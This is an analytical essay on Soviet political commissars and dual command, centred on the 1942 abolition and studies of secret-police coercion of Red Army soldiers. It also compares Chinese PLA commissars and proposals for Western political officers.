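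In Order No. 227, issued in July 1942, Stalin told the whole army that he could no longer tolerate commanders who let cowards run the battlefield. In October the Presidium praised commanders' devotion to the motherland, though they were largely the same people as ten weeks earlier. These statements are compatible, because a ruler can think his officers weak without suspecting them of plotting against him. Commissars had been most useful against plots, so Stalin could abolish dual command while still thinking his commanders weak.

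The army was also short of officers. Reporters at TIME thought that the decree showed Stalin's confidence in his officers, and that it would give the army thousands of new ones to replace those who had died that summer. *The Change Of Seasons* suggests that the shortage was probably the main reason commissars moved to command posts. The shortage explains these transfers better than it explains the abolition. The Presidium created a political deputy's post for each commissar's post it abolished, so the change saved no manpower in itself. The army could have moved able commissars into command without changing who signed orders, and it had already started to do so.

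Commanders wanted dual command abolished, as they had in 1940. Ivan Konev, who led the Western Front that autumn, later recalled writing to Stalin to ask for it. His letter may have helped, but memoirs tend to exaggerate their authors' influence, and Stalin had ignored generals on larger matters. The conduct of Lev Mekhlis may have done more to persuade him. Mekhlis, still head of the Political Administration, had spent the spring in Crimea as Moscow's representative, overriding the front's commander. After the Germans destroyed the front in May, Stalin demoted Mekhlis and removed him as head of the Political Administration.

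Stalin drew an interesting conclusion from cases like this. *The Change Of Seasons* retells a story by General Konstantin Rokossovsky, who watched Stalin question a front commander he had just dismissed. The man complained that a representative of the high command had interfered with his orders, and held conferences when it was time to act. Stalin asked whether he had a telephone. He did, but he hadn't dared to complain, and Stalin told him that this was what he was being punished for. Under dual command, interference from a representative would have been a fair excuse. Stalin was now holding one man responsible for the result, and for getting rid of whatever stood in his way. (The representative's punishment doesn't come into the story.)

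Late that summer Pravda also promoted competence by printing *The Front*, a play whose basic idea, according to its author, came from Stalin. In it, a young general who understands modern war replaces an old civil-war hero surrounded by yes-men. A commissar brings this about, so Stalin was hardly using the play to turn the public against commissars.

The crisis of 1942 alone is the weakest explanation for abolishing dual command, since the crisis of 1941 had led the government to restore it. Order No. 227 probably explains why the two crises had opposite results. In July 1941 commissars were the government's main new means of stopping troops from running away. By October 1942 it had penal units, blocking detachments and a standing rule that unauthorised retreat was treason. It had also had fifteen months to see that its generals were loyal. There was less risk for commissars to guard against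 by countersigning orders, and other people were doing much of that work. No document states this reasoning, but it explains the timing better than the shortage of officers or Konev's letter does.

### The controls that survived

| Control | Before 9 October 1942 | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Political officer in a regiment or division | Signed every order and answered equally for the unit | Served under the commander, but could report on him separately |
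| Military council of an army or front | Included political members with a say over orders | Kept its political members, who could no longer block orders |
| Special sections | Belonged to the secret police | Unchanged until April 1943, then became SMERSH |
| Penal units and blocking detachments | In force since July | In force |

The political deputy was subordinate to the commander in military matters but could report his opinion of the commander through a channel the commander did not control. The commander could now act without waiting for anyone, but he still had to consider what his deputy might write afterwards.

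Armies and fronts kept their military councils, and the political members were often well-connected men who were hard for a general to ignore. Presidential Library's *Resolution of the USSR GKO No. 3569* (1943) records the State Defence Committee appointing members to the councils of three armies in June 1943, eight months after dual command was abolished. The committee put the member it removed at the disposal of the Red Army's Main Political Administration, so the old political hierarchy was still supplying men for at least some of these posts.

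The abolition of dual command in 1942 did not change the special sections. In April 1943 the government moved them out of the secret police and into the defence commissariat under the name SMERSH, short for "death to spies". Their head, Viktor Abakumov, reported directly to Stalin. A regimental commander had no more authority over the SMERSH officer in his unit than he'd had over the special section.

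Party membership in the forces also grew, according to *The Change Of Seasons*, from 654,000 at the start of 1941 to 1.9 million two years later, slightly more than half of the party. About a third of the increase came in 1942, and most of that year's growth came between May and December, the months around the abolition. Decades later Kern still described redundant lines of control reaching down to the lowest levels of the Soviet military.

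Officers did gain a lot of status. A wartime US bulletin on the Lone Sentry site reports that the government restored tsarist-style shoulder boards in January 1943. In July it restored the title of officer, which the revolution had abolished. Lieutenants earned almost thirteen times as much as privates. Like the decree, these measures tied officers to the regime by giving them more to lose.

### Did the army fight better without commissars?

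On 19 November 1942, 41 days after the decree, the Red Army attacked on both sides of Stalingrad and surrounded the German Sixth Army within five days. Too much else had changed at the same time to tell whether the decree contributed.

*The Change Of Seasons* gives Soviet production in 1942 as 24,446 tanks and 22,681 combat aircraft, over three times as many tanks as in 1941 and about two-thirds more aircraft. Germany built 5,958 tanks in 1942. By November the Soviet Union had 6.5 million men in the field against about 4 million Germans and their allies. During the year the army created 28 rifle corps headquarters to replace improvised groups that had often lacked the staff and radios to run several divisions at once. In September it began to form mechanised corps with more infantry to support the tanks. Planning also improved. Stalin had largely directed the failed winter and spring offensives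 himself, but Zhukov and Vasilevsky planned the November offensive, had more than two months to prepare it, and aimed it at the weak Romanian armies on the German flanks.

Two other battles make the decree look less important. In December 1941 the Red Army drove the Germans back from Moscow, its first great victory of the war, while commissars still had to sign every order. On 25 November 1942, six days after the Stalingrad attack began, Zhukov launched another large offensive near Rzhev, west of Moscow, under the same new rules. It failed with terrible losses. Konev commanded one of the two fronts that carried it out.

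Stalingrad was still the kind of operation in which ending dual command should have helped. Once tank corps had broken through, their commanders were moving many miles a day, and waiting for a commissar to approve each change of direction could have delayed them long enough to lose a bridge. But headquarters had planned the main movements beforehand, as it had for Zhukov at Khalkhin Gol, where the Red Army won with commissars in place. Ending dual command therefore probably brought a real but fairly small gain at Stalingrad.

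Nobody can measure the effect of abolishing dual command from the decree alone, because in October 1942 the Presidium changed the rule for the whole army at once, leaving no regiments under the old system for comparison. Frunze had introduced sole command unit by unit in the 1920s, so an inspector could in principle have compared regiments with and without it.

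## What do wartime personnel records show about watching soldiers and how they fight?

The special sections allow a comparison that the October decree does not, because some divisions had dozens of these secret-police officers and others had one, and the numbers changed from month to month. *Fratricidal Coercion in Modern War* (Lyall and Zhukov, 2025) uses these differences to estimate how soldiers fight under fratricidal coercion, meaning threats from their own side and the violence behind them.

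Their count covers only the officers whose job was to find and punish disloyal soldiers, and leaves out commissars, political deputies and company political instructors. The results are therefore about secret-police coercion of soldiers, not dual command over commanders, though they are relevant to lost initiative.

### Counting the secret police

The Russian organisation Memorial has compiled the service histories of 41,383 secret-police officers. Lyall and Zhukov found that 25,079 of them had served in the special sections or in SMERSH, their successor from 1943, and worked out which unit each man was in and when. An average division had ten of these officers at a time, but the 303rd Rifle Division had 243 in November 1943. From September 1941 the officers also commanded blocking companies of about 100 ordinary soldiers, who are not included in the count.

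The researchers took their data on soldiers from the Russian defence ministry's digitised personnel records, which are complete enough to place nearly 8.5 million men in a particular unit and month. This gave them monthly figures for 1,048 divisions from June 1941 to May 1945. For each division and month, they calculated what share of the men who left the division had died, gone missing, surrendered, deserted or been punished, and what share of its men had won medals for valour.

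They expected that in divisions with more secret police, fewer men would run away, more would follow orders, and fewer would take initiative beyond their orders. Because no archive records these behaviors directly, they treated missing men, prisoners and deserters as a sign of running away, deaths and wounds as a sign of following orders, and medals as a sign of initiative.

The secret police sent more officers where they expected trouble, so a direct comparison of divisions would be misleading. According to *Appendices*, the paper's online supplement, they sent more to infantry divisions and to those whose soldiers were older, more rural or less often ethnic Russian. Lyall and Zhukov therefore gave each division, battle and month of the war its own baseline. In effect, they tested whether a division's losses differed in months when it had more secret police than usual, after allowing for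 the battle it was in and for what was happening across the army.

This doesn't remove every bias. The secret police may have reinforced a division just as its discipline was failing, which would make the police look worse at preventing flight than they were, so a finding of less flight is more believable. They may also have reinforced divisions that were about to attack and would have lost more men anyway, which makes a finding of more deaths less believable.

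### What changed when the special section doubled

| Outcome | Average division, per month | Change when the number of secret police doubles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Killed | 39.6% | Up 0.52 points |
| Missing | 12% | Down 1.4 points |
| Prisoner | 2.2% | Down 0.2 points |
| Deserted | 0.2% | Down 0.06 points |
| Punished | 0.9% | No clear change |
| Medal for valour | 16.4% | Down 0.34 points |

Most of the remaining records are of men who left through ordinary discharge or transfer.

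The drop in missing men, about 12 percent, is the largest and most reliable result, and it holds in almost every check in the supplement. Lyall and Zhukov randomly reassigned the secret police among divisions in their data 10,000 times, and no reassignment produced an effect as large. The rise in deaths is less reliable, and is no longer statistically clear once they account for the number of secret police in neighbouring divisions. The fall in medals holds up better but is small, about one medal in fifty.

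Lyall and Zhukov also convert the shares into numbers of soldiers. They report that doubling the special section meant two fewer missing and three more dead each month, so that for every two men it kept from fleeing, three stayed and died. This conversion is wrong because they took 1.4 percent of 137, the average number of missing per month, and 0.52 percent of 549, the average number of dead. The 1.4 percentage points are a share of all the division's monthly records, so they should have multiplied by the total number of records.

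The supplement gives the 137 missing as 12 percent of the monthly total and the 549 dead as 39.6 percent, so the total is between 1,100 and 1,400. Doubling the special section then means 16 to 19 fewer missing and six or seven more dead. With these corrected figures, nearly three fewer men went missing for each additional death, so the tradeoff looks much better for the secret police than it does in the paper.

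(The supplement describes the effects as if the calculation used natural logarithms. If it did, all the effects of doubling are about 30 percent smaller than in the table. The ratio of missing to dead stays the same.)

Even the six or seven extra deaths may not have happened, because the share killed can rise when the total number of records falls. Take 1,000 records, with 396 men killed and 120 missing, and suppose that the special section stops 16 men from disappearing and changes nothing else. That leaves 984 records. The missing are now 104, or 10.6 percent, down 1.4 points. The dead are still 396, but that is now 40.2 percent, up 0.6 points. Lyall and Zhukov estimate the rise at 0.52 points in the paper and 0.63 in the supplement. Their results fit either explanation: the secret police kept men in the line and nobody extra died, or more men died and the total number of records stayed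 the same. Counting the dead in each month would settle it, and Lyall and Zhukov have published their data.

The records also undercount prisoners. Stalin's Order No. 270 of August 1941 treated surrender as treason and threatened the families of captured men, so commanders usually reported prisoners as missing. A senior defence ministry official said in 2011 that about 90 percent of the officially missing had been captured.

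Lyall and Zhukov considered whether commanders under closer watch changed their reports. They think it unlikely, partly because a commander hiding that his men had fled would have had no reason to change the number of dead. But he could have hidden it by listing missing men as killed, which would have lowered the count of missing and raised the count of dead. This would also have spared the men's families. How often this happened is unknown, but fear encourages this kind of false reporting.

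### Two divisions at Leningrad

Lyall and Zhukov also compared two infantry divisions that defended Leningrad in the autumn of 1941. A computer matched pairs of divisions from the same battle and army that had similar numbers of records but different numbers of secret police. From the ten pairs with the largest gaps in secret-police numbers, they chose a well-documented one by hand. The 168th Division had 57 secret-police officers and the 90th had one. The two had similar numbers of men, guns and vehicles on paper, and from mid-September they fought side by side near Kolpino, south of the city.

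The 168th's special section set up checkpoints on the roads and sent groups of fleeing soldiers back to the front. The division retreated in reasonable order and then counterattacked three times in the middle of October. The 90th disintegrated, with soldiers ignoring orders to counterattack and some putting on civilian clothes and slipping away. On 10 October its commander and commissar reported that only 600 men were available for duty. The division recorded only one counterattack in six weeks. It also asked headquarters for more men for its special section.

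The figures for October come from Lyall and Zhukov.

| October 1941 | 168th Division | 90th Division |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secret-police officers | 57 | 1 |
| Personnel records | 437 | 381 |
| Killed | 33.9% | 18.9% |
| Missing | 33.6% | 34.1% |
| Prisoners | 3.7% | 20.2% |
| Punished | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| Medals for valour | 1.8% | 5.0% |

The 168th had far fewer men captured and far more killed. The percentage difference in medals looks large, but it comes from about 8 men in one division and 19 in the other.

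Going from one secret-police officer to 57 is nearly six doublings. If each doubling had its average army-wide effect, the 168th's share of dead would have been about 3 points higher than the 90th's, and its combined share of missing and prisoners about 9 points lower. The actual gaps were 15 and 17 points. Either the secret police mattered much more in the chaos of 1941 than later, or the two divisions also differed in some other way.

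Disorganisation is an obvious possible explanation for the 90th Division's lost prisoners. Three of its commanders died in action, one after two days in the job, and a tribunal sentenced a fourth to eight years' hard labour. Soldiers remembered having no leadership and no communication with their officers. A division this disorganised would have lost prisoners however many secret police it had, and the disorganisation may be why it had only one. Lyall and Zhukov answer that disorganised divisions usually have more dead as well as more missing, unlike the 90th. But they measured disorganisation by how new a division was, which is a poor measure for one that keeps losing its commander.

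Both divisions had commissars because dual command was in force throughout the battle, so the commissar's signature can't explain why only one held together.

Close monitoring may affect how commanders fight. General Andrei Bondarev, who led the 168th, ordered many local counterattacks without an artillery bombardment, even when guns were available and his subordinates thought the bombardment necessary. In a 2021 draft of the paper, Lyall and Zhukov suggest that a commander who fears punishment might do this because a frontal attack in close formation takes little planning, is easy to control, and gives soldiers few chances to slip away. If it fails, he has lost men, but nobody can accuse him of excessive caution. This explanation fits Bondarev's orders but doesn't prove his motive, because his own superiors may have demanded attacks before the guns were ready.

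### Soldiers from places with more arrests

In *Fighting for Tyranny*, Rozenas, Talibova and Zhukov (2022) studied a related question, whether Stalin's prewar terror changed how soldiers who had witnessed it fought in the war. They linked the records of 11.6 million soldiers born in Soviet Russia with 2.15 million political arrests, and counted the arrests within 10 kilometres of each soldier's birthplace. The two studies share an author and many records, so they are not independent.

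Places with many arrests differed in other ways from places with few. To limit this problem, Rozenas and colleagues compared soldiers born in the same 25-by-25-kilometre square. The police filled quotas rather arbitrarily, so which of two neighbouring villages suffered more was partly a matter of chance.

Their other method compared birthplaces on either side of regional borders. Some regional police chiefs were more zealous than others, and about 47 more people were arrested near a typical birthplace on the harsher side. Distance from roads and railways, farmland and the number of state farms did not change abruptly at the border. The government had also redrawn many of these borders shortly before the terror, so a village could easily have ended up on the other side.

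The table shows the difference between a soldier from a place with no arrests and one from a place with 32 arrests. At least a quarter of birthplaces had fewer than 32.

| Outcome | All soldiers | Same-square comparison | Border comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Killed or wounded | 21.4% | Up 1.8 points | Up 6.3 points |
| Missing, captured, deserted or punished | 25.6% | Down 0.4 points | Down 1.8 points |
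| Medal for valour | 17.9% | Down 0.7 points | Down 3.1 points |

Soldiers from more heavily repressed places were more likely to die, less likely to flee, and won fewer medals. The result for flight is statistically the weakest, although the drop in missing men, taken alone, is clearer. The border comparison gives much larger effects, perhaps because arrests seemed more arbitrary there or because something else changed at the border. A zealous region might have sent its conscripts to the front sooner, though Rozenas and colleagues found no jump at the border in the dates when soldiers began or ended their service.

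They explain the pattern with a small model. Each soldier would make a certain effort if left alone. Repression lowers that effort, because he is less willing to fight for a state that arrested his neighbours. It also makes him expect punishment if he does less than ordered. He then chooses the effort that minimises the sum of two terms. The first is the squared distance between his effort and the effort he would make if left alone. The second applies only if he falls short of the order, and is the squared shortfall multiplied by a weight that grows with repression.

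Suppose an order requires an effort of 10, repression lowers every soldier's inclination by 1, and soldiers give equal weight to following their inclination and avoiding punishment for falling short. A reluctant soldier who would have made an effort of 4 now wants to make 3, but settles halfway between 3 and 10, at 6.5. An eager soldier who would have made 13 now makes 12, because he still exceeds the order and has no punishment to fear. Repression moves both soldiers closer to the required 10.

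To test whether repression changed more than the average soldier's effort, Rozenas and colleagues built an index of how hard each unit fought. Units whose soldiers came from more repressed places scored slightly higher on average, and fewer of them scored very low or very high. Lyall and Zhukov add that an eager soldier may also hold back because he thinks any departure from the norm is dangerous, even doing too much.

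Another possible explanation is that the army treated these soldiers differently, perhaps by putting them in deadlier positions and denying them medals. Rozenas and colleagues found little sign of this. Men from heavily repressed places were promoted as often as others and were slightly less likely to serve in the infantry. A unit commander knew about a soldier's family and politics, but not how many of his neighbours the police had arrested.

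Among men serving in the same unit at the same time, the difference in deaths was smaller but remained, and the difference in fleeing was at least as large as before. The difference in medals nearly vanished, to about 0.1 points, so there is little evidence that soldiers in the same battalion differed in initiative because of where they grew up.

### Do medals measure initiative?

Both studies count only awards that Soviet officers gave to individuals for risking their lives, such as the medal For Courage and the Order of Glory. These awards required a written account of the soldier's actions. Rozenas and colleagues checked the measure against 225 major battles and found that units won more medals in battles where the Red Army gained ground. This is weaker support than it seems, because winning armies give out medals generously whether or not their soldiers showed more initiative.

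A medal also depends on a superior who sees the act, survives, and thinks it safe to recommend the man. In a division full of secret police, a commander might hesitate to recommend a soldier who could be arrested the next month. A low medal count would then reflect his caution, and his soldiers might be as brave as anyone else's. Lyall and Zhukov note that order in the 90th Division had broken down so completely that many men were fighting to escape encirclement, and some of their medals probably reflect that.

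Medals also provide very little evidence of how soldiers fought in 1941 and 1942, when commissars had to countersign orders, because about 90 percent of Soviet valour awards were for actions in the second half of the war.

But the main difficulty is that individual bravery is only one part of initiative. The battalion commander whom Marshal Blyukher found sitting opposite an exposed enemy in 1935, waiting for an order, may have been very brave, but he was unwilling to decide for himself. An officer who moves his battalion to a better position without permission may save a hundred lives without doing anything that the medal For Courage was meant to reward. Medals are a reasonable but noisy measure of whether riflemen did more than the minimum under fire, and a poor measure of whether commanders used their own judgement, the kind of initiative that dual command most directly threatened.

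### Blocking detachments in other wars

Many armies besides the Soviet Union's have posted troops behind their own lines as blocking detachments. In their 2021 draft, Lyall and Zhukov looked at 825 cases of a country or other warring party fighting a conventional war between 1800 and 2011, and found blocking detachments in 146 of them. Of the 229 parties, 70 used them at least once. Dictatorships used them only slightly more often than democracies. Inequality between ethnic groups within the army was a better predictor. Half of the armies with extreme inequality used them, compared with a tenth of the most equal ones. In a talk in February 2026, Lyall and Zhukov gave recent examples from Russia's war in Ukraine of violence against an army's own men, including a general who threatened retreating conscripts with a pistol.

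To find out whether the Soviet pattern holds elsewhere, Lyall and Zhukov analysed 526 land battles in 75 wars between 1939 and 2011. On average, armies with blocking detachments had more dead and wounded and lost a larger share of their force. The Soviet records contain nothing about German losses, so they can't show whether coerced soldiers inflicted enough extra losses on the enemy to make up for their own. In the wider set of battles, armies with blocking detachments had a worse loss-exchange ratio on average, meaning that they inflicted fewer losses for each one they suffered.

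It is less clear whether blocking detachments stopped men from running. Lyall and Zhukov report fewer missing soldiers in armies that had them, but that result weakens when they leave out the Second World War, and they call this part of the evidence inconclusive in the supplement. The evidence that coercion helped therefore comes mainly from the Soviet data, while the comparison between countries shows the added casualties more clearly.

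Since 1939, countries and other parties that used blocking detachments have won 27.8 percent of their wars and lost 42 percent. Those without them have won 37.3 percent and lost 30 percent. After allowing for each country's usual record, its power and several other factors, Lyall and Zhukov estimate that blocking detachments lower the probability of winning by 0.5.

That estimate is too large to take literally, given that armies without blocking detachments won only 37.3 percent of the time. The raw gap in win rates is less than 10 points. Because each country has its own baseline, the estimate depends on countries that used blocking detachments in some wars but not others, and there can't be many. The margin of error runs from 0.1 to 0.9.

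Lyall and Zhukov warn that none of these estimates shows causation, because an army that is already losing may turn to coercion as a "gamble for resurrection". Stalin ordered blocking companies into infantry regiments in September 1941, when the Red Army was losing, and issued Order No. 227 after the collapse in the south the following summer. A researcher who looked only at those months would find blocking detachments wherever the Red Army was being beaten. The same problem affects the casualty figures for single battles, since a desperate army also loses more men. But the Soviet Union won its war, and if it would have collapsed without coercion, the gamble succeeded.

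### What carries over to commissars?

The Soviet study could not have detected even a large effect of dual command. Every division had a commissar before 9 October 1942 and none did afterwards, and Lyall and Zhukov gave each month its own baseline, which removed the effect of any change that hit the whole army at once. Neither study measures delay or divided responsibility.

*Appendices* repeats the main calculation using only men ranked junior lieutenant or above. Having more secret police in the special section reduced flight among officers less than among soldiers generally, and had no clear effect on how many became prisoners. But officers' medals fell by about as much as everyone else's, which suggests a similar loss of initiative. Most of these men were probably platoon and company officers, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to a division commander working alongside a commissar.

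The pattern also outlasted dual command. The link between secret police and deaths was strongest in December 1942, two months after the Presidium abolished the commissars, and it continued more weakly until the end of the war. The fall in medals grew over time, although most medals were awarded in those later years. If medals reflect even part of initiative, giving commanders sole authority did not restore it while the special sections remained.

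In divisions that had lost more than seven officers to arrest in the purge of 1937 and 1938, a larger special section was associated with a bigger fall in medals than in divisions that had lost fewer. This evidence covers only about a tenth of the infantry divisions, because the army formed most of the others after the purge. It fits the view that fear from 1937 made men more cautious about the secret police in 1943, though few of the men in those divisions by then can have been there for the arrests.

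The conformity argument probably applies even more strongly to commanders than to soldiers, though neither study tests this. A soldier's orders are usually specific, so he knows how to stay safe from the special section. A division commander's orders leave much more to his judgment, so he has more reason to hold back, even if only the special section is watching him.

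## Did commissars also strengthen armies, and why do China and Russia still have them?

Commissars checked orders, but they also taught soldiers to read, explained what the war was for, and worked to get them food and letters from home. If this made soldiers fight better, it offsets some of the delay and caution that commissars caused, and a ruler who keeps them may gain more than protection from a coup.

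### What political workers did for soldiers

Teaching is the most plausible way that commissars strengthened armies, because a soldier who can read can use a manual or a written order whatever he thinks of the party. *Of Horses and Men*, a chapter on the Red Army between the world wars, describes both commanders and men as typically poorly educated peasants. In some units most of the men spoke no Russian and struggled to understand their Russian commanders. Trotsky's 1921 order on literacy, which appears in *The Red Army on a Peace Footing*, excused illiterate soldiers from almost all other duties while they took classes, barred them from leave until they finished, and offered awards to the units with the best results.

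Political workers also looked after soldiers' daily lives. *The Political Officer in the Soviet Army* (O'Grady, 1980), a US Army major's study, reports that in the 1970s political deputies ran clubs, libraries and sports, and saw to the mail, hygiene and food. In one story, a soldier learned by telegram that his mother was ill, but the telegram did not include the permit he needed to travel. The deputy went to the post office with him and sent an urgent telegram to the authorities. O'Grady concluded that deputies presumably made their units more effective, since they took work off the commander and were increasingly competent officers themselves. But he warned that a commander who left his men's welfare to his deputy might have little contact with them except when giving orders. O'Grady relied on Soviet publications, which he calls sometimes self-serving, so the stories are better evidence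 of what the party wanted from a deputy than of what the average one did.

It is harder to tell whether commissars raised morale in battle. Dale, in *For what and for whom were we fighting?*, quotes the historian Jochen Hellbeck, who calls ideology "the cement" that the Red Army's command used to bind its soldiers together. Hellbeck draws on more than 200 interviews that Soviet historians recorded around the end of the battle of Stalingrad. In Rutgers Today's *Jochen Hellbeck’s book among first to give voice to Soviet defenders*, he describes a huge drive to recruit party members during the battle, and says that the party's appeals to defend the homeland "registered widely". The interviewees had survived, had just won, and were talking to an official commission, but Hellbeck still finds them surprisingly candid, partly because the interviewers asked open questions. The government later suppressed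 the transcripts, which supports his view.

Other historians give ideology less credit. Reese, in *Why Stalin's Soldiers Fought*, argues that many men fought out of loyalty to historic Russia and hatred of the invaders. Dale thinks that songs, jokes, letters and shared cigarettes mattered as much as ideology or the party's agitators. They largely agree that fear was not enough. Dale, citing Reese, reports that the secret police caught nearly 1.25 million men away from their units without papers in 1942 and 1943. Threats did not hold everyone, so some persuasion must have helped to keep the rest fighting, but commissars were only one source of it.

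Accounts of commissars as leaders under fire contradict each other. Leonid Brezhnev, a wartime political officer who later led the Soviet Union, wrote that soldiers needed to know that the man ordering them to hold would be standing beside them. Nikolai Nikulin, a veteran whom Dale quotes, remembered commissars trying to drum the cry "For Stalin!" into the men, and said that "commissars weren't in the attack". Neither man was impartial, since Brezhnev had a reputation to protect and Nikulin held a grudge. Commissars certainly died in large numbers, and some took over when commanders fell.

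The weakest argument for commissars is that they protected soldiers from incompetent officers. Most commissars knew less about tactics than the officers they judged. They were better placed to notice theft, drunkenness or cruelty, but in his late 1941 order against beatings and shootings, Stalin accused commissars as well as commanders.

Small Wars Journal's *Why Xi’s Search for Loyalty is Strangling the PLA’s Effectiveness* (2026) is hostile to political control in today's People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. But it accepts that such control probably improved the army's loyalty, discipline and morale in the Korean War.

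A political deputy could do almost all of this work, so the best argument for giving a commissar equal rank is that the commander is more likely to listen to him. A junior officer who wants a truck for the mail will usually lose to a commander who wants it for ammunition. This justifies giving a political officer some standing in the unit, but hardly the power to stop an attack.

### Were the party and the army rivals?

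During the Cold War, Western scholars disagreed about how much friction existed between Soviet officers and the party. Roman Kolkowicz's *Political controls in the Red Army; professional autonomy versus political integration* (RAND, 1966) described overlapping, rival authorities. Commanders faced criticism from party officials, political deputies and their own subordinates, and the party kept them unsure of their standing. Party leaders knew that this hurt morale and efficiency, but accepted the damage in order to keep control.

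William Odom, a US Army officer and scholar, rejected this picture in the 1970s. He argued that Soviet generals were party members who had risen through the same system as the officials supervising them and wanted much the same things. Officers and party officials could be found on both sides of quarrels over budgets and policy. Timothy Colton argued in 1979 that political officers mostly cooperated with their commanders. Both wanted good inspection reports, and political officers often helped commanders hide problems from Moscow.

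Herspring (1999), in *Samuel Huntington and Communist Civil-Military Relations*, adds that the party controlled officers in the early 1920s by imposing its politics on them, but that their relations with political officers became "more symbiotic" as they came to hold the regime's values themselves. In East Germany, the two groups were never as hostile to each other as Huntington had expected.

If Kolkowicz is right, political officers do an army great harm because every commander works beside an opponent, but they also protect the ruler from a real danger. If Odom is right, commanders gain little from disobeying, so a political officer rarely finds anything to stop. He still has to be paid, and he still takes up time, especially if orders must wait for his signature. So political officers do less harm where the ruler has less need of them. On Colton's view, a political officer who gets on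 well with the commander does little damage in battle, but his reports are of little use to the ruler.

O'Grady's evidence mostly favours Odom and Colton over Kolkowicz. He puts the share of officers in the party or its youth league at about 90 percent, and thinks few junior political officers would have worked against a commander's wishes. The best case for Kolkowicz is Georgy Zhukov, who became defence minister in the 1950s. He abolished political officers in companies, barred the others from rising above colonel, and attacked the practice of criticising commanders at party meetings. In 1957 the party leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sacked him and reversed the reforms. Even so, O'Grady describes Zhukov as a loyal Communist and knows of no serious challenge after his.

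These scholars were writing mainly about an army with political deputies. In 1937, when commissars had to sign orders and the police were arresting generals, Kolkowicz's description fits much better. Herspring's account of growing partnership also fits those years poorly, since by then most commanders already belonged to the party.

### How the Chinese army works now

The Chinese Communist Party created its army and appointed its first commissars in 1929, according to *China's Military Political Commissar System in Comparative Perspective* (Allen, Chao and Kinsella, 2013). Regiments and larger units have a political commissar, battalions a political director and companies a political instructor. The commissar and the commander hold equal rank, an arrangement the Chinese call dual leadership.

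The main difference from Soviet dual command is that a party committee decides all major matters, from operations to personnel and logistics. Major Yuhan Lim (2026), in *Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars?*, explains that a standing committee of five or six leading members handles daily business. The commissar is usually its secretary and the commander its deputy secretary. *PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (2025), a US Army paper, sets out how a unit approves a plan. In a brigade it would go roughly like this:

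1. The staff draws up the plan.
2. The party committee reviews it and votes on any major decision. The commander and the commissar must both accept the vote.
3. The commissar approves the plan for the party, and the commander gives final approval.
4. The commander runs the military side, and the commissar runs political work, discipline and morale.
5. In an emergency the commander can decide alone, but he must report the decision to the committee afterwards.

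According to Lim, only the commander may act alone in an emergency, while according to the US Army paper, either man may. If the paper is right, a commander and a commissar could issue conflicting orders during one. Lim also admits that the definition of an emergency may be too vague. A commander who acts alone will later have to justify himself to a committee that the commissar usually leads, so a cautious officer may decide that it is safer to call a meeting.

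Experts also disagree about whether the commander or the commissar has more power. Wortzel (2024), in *The PLA and Mission Command*, thinks the commissar tends to dominate, because he controls promotions, awards and the files on everyone's political reliability, including the commander's. Lim cites the scholar You Ji, who argued that commissars had always been the junior partners, since commanders and their subordinates outnumber political officers on the committees. Both could be right, since a commander may win the vote on tomorrow's attack and still worry about what the commissar can do to his career. Sources also differ on what the commissar reports. Lim writes that he gives the commander's superior his view of the commander's performance, but according to the US Army paper, he reports only on loyalty and obedience to party policy.

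Chinese commissars generally know more about fighting than their Soviet predecessors of 1918 did. Many started as company officers on the command track. In the navy they must pass examinations in naval operations. Five past air force commissars had already held senior command posts, and three later became air force commander. In 1988, during a clash with Vietnam at Johnson South Reef, the commissar of the frigate *Yingtan* replaced the captain and directed the fighting.

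China keeps the system for a fairly simple reason. Timothy Heath of RAND argues, in a study reported by EurAsian Times' *US-China War*, that the army's primary job is to keep the party in power. China has not fought a large war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so any fighting strength lost to the system has done the party little harm. In the earlier invented example, dual command was best for a ruler who had much to fear from his officers and not too much to lose in a war. Chinese leaders may see themselves in that position. Lim (2024), a different author, notes that Xi Jinping's reforms reorganised much of the army for modern war but left the party committees and commissars largely unchanged. Wortzel says there is "no debate" in China about keeping commissars.

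Some Chinese officers want commanders to have more freedom. In 2022 four of them published an article on mission command, the Western practice of giving a subordinate a goal and letting him choose how to reach it. They quoted Engels, Mao and Xi, which Wortzel reads as cover against political criticism. Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future*, expect the army to adopt the idea unevenly. They think that even if the party embraced it, dual command would still slow decisions and front-line units might gain "autonomy in name only". In Military Times' *China’s military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns* (2025), Beauchamp-Mustafaga gave the reformers' answer, that the party could let commanders carry out operations their own way and keep tight control when it matters. The emergency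 rule already promises something like this, so the bigger problem may be whether officers dare to use it.

### Should other armies copy commissars, or exploit them?

Major Lim, who commands an infantry battalion in Singapore, argues that Western armies dismiss commissars too quickly. He says most military decisions are not urgent, and commanders already consult their staffs before making them. Commander and commissar can avoid confusion by putting decisions in writing and agreeing beforehand how to settle disputes. Western commanders also accept non-military limits from military lawyers and the diplomats who advise senior US officers. Lim thinks a commissar might have helped the United States in Vietnam and the Middle East, where it won battles without reaching its political goals.

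He does not propose copying the Chinese system. His political officers would serve only in brigades and larger units and might rank one step below the commander. They would connect operations to political aims but not police soldiers' opinions. He leaves open whether they should be civilians, career specialists or ordinary officers on rotation.

A political officer whom the commander outranks and can overrule is closer to the political deputy who replaced the Soviet commissar in 1942 than to the commissars of 1918 or 1941. Lim defends dual command, and even compares the commander and commissar to a child's two parents, but the design he proposes keeps unity of command, and his lawyers and diplomats advise a commander without sharing his authority. His example of Vietnam is also doubtful, because many of the decisions that kept American victories from leading to overall success came from Washington,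 and an adviser in a brigade could not have changed them.

Taiwan kept political officers in its army but took away most of their power. Under martial law they enforced loyalty to the ruling party and its presidents. By 2013, according to Allen and colleagues, their job was to promote loyalty to the state and help soldiers with personal problems, and they could not interfere in operations. This suggests that Lim's officer is possible, but it is little evidence that he would improve strategy.

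National Review's *More Political Interference Will Hurt, Not Help, the U.S. Military* (2022) had already objected that Soviet and Chinese commissars revealed their leaders' lack of confidence in their own commanders. Lim replies that every army serves politics, so a commander who accepts civilian control has no reason to resent someone who explains what the civilians want. That works if the political officer only explains. If he also reports on the commander, an American commander would have to wonder what happens to his own career when the other party wins an election.

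The US Army paper credits China's political officers with improving cohesion, limiting corruption and dealing quickly with soldiers' problems. But it predicts that the need for consensus will delay decisions and that disagreements will undermine units. It recommends that American forces try to set commanders against commissars and cause confusion and delay in the party committees.

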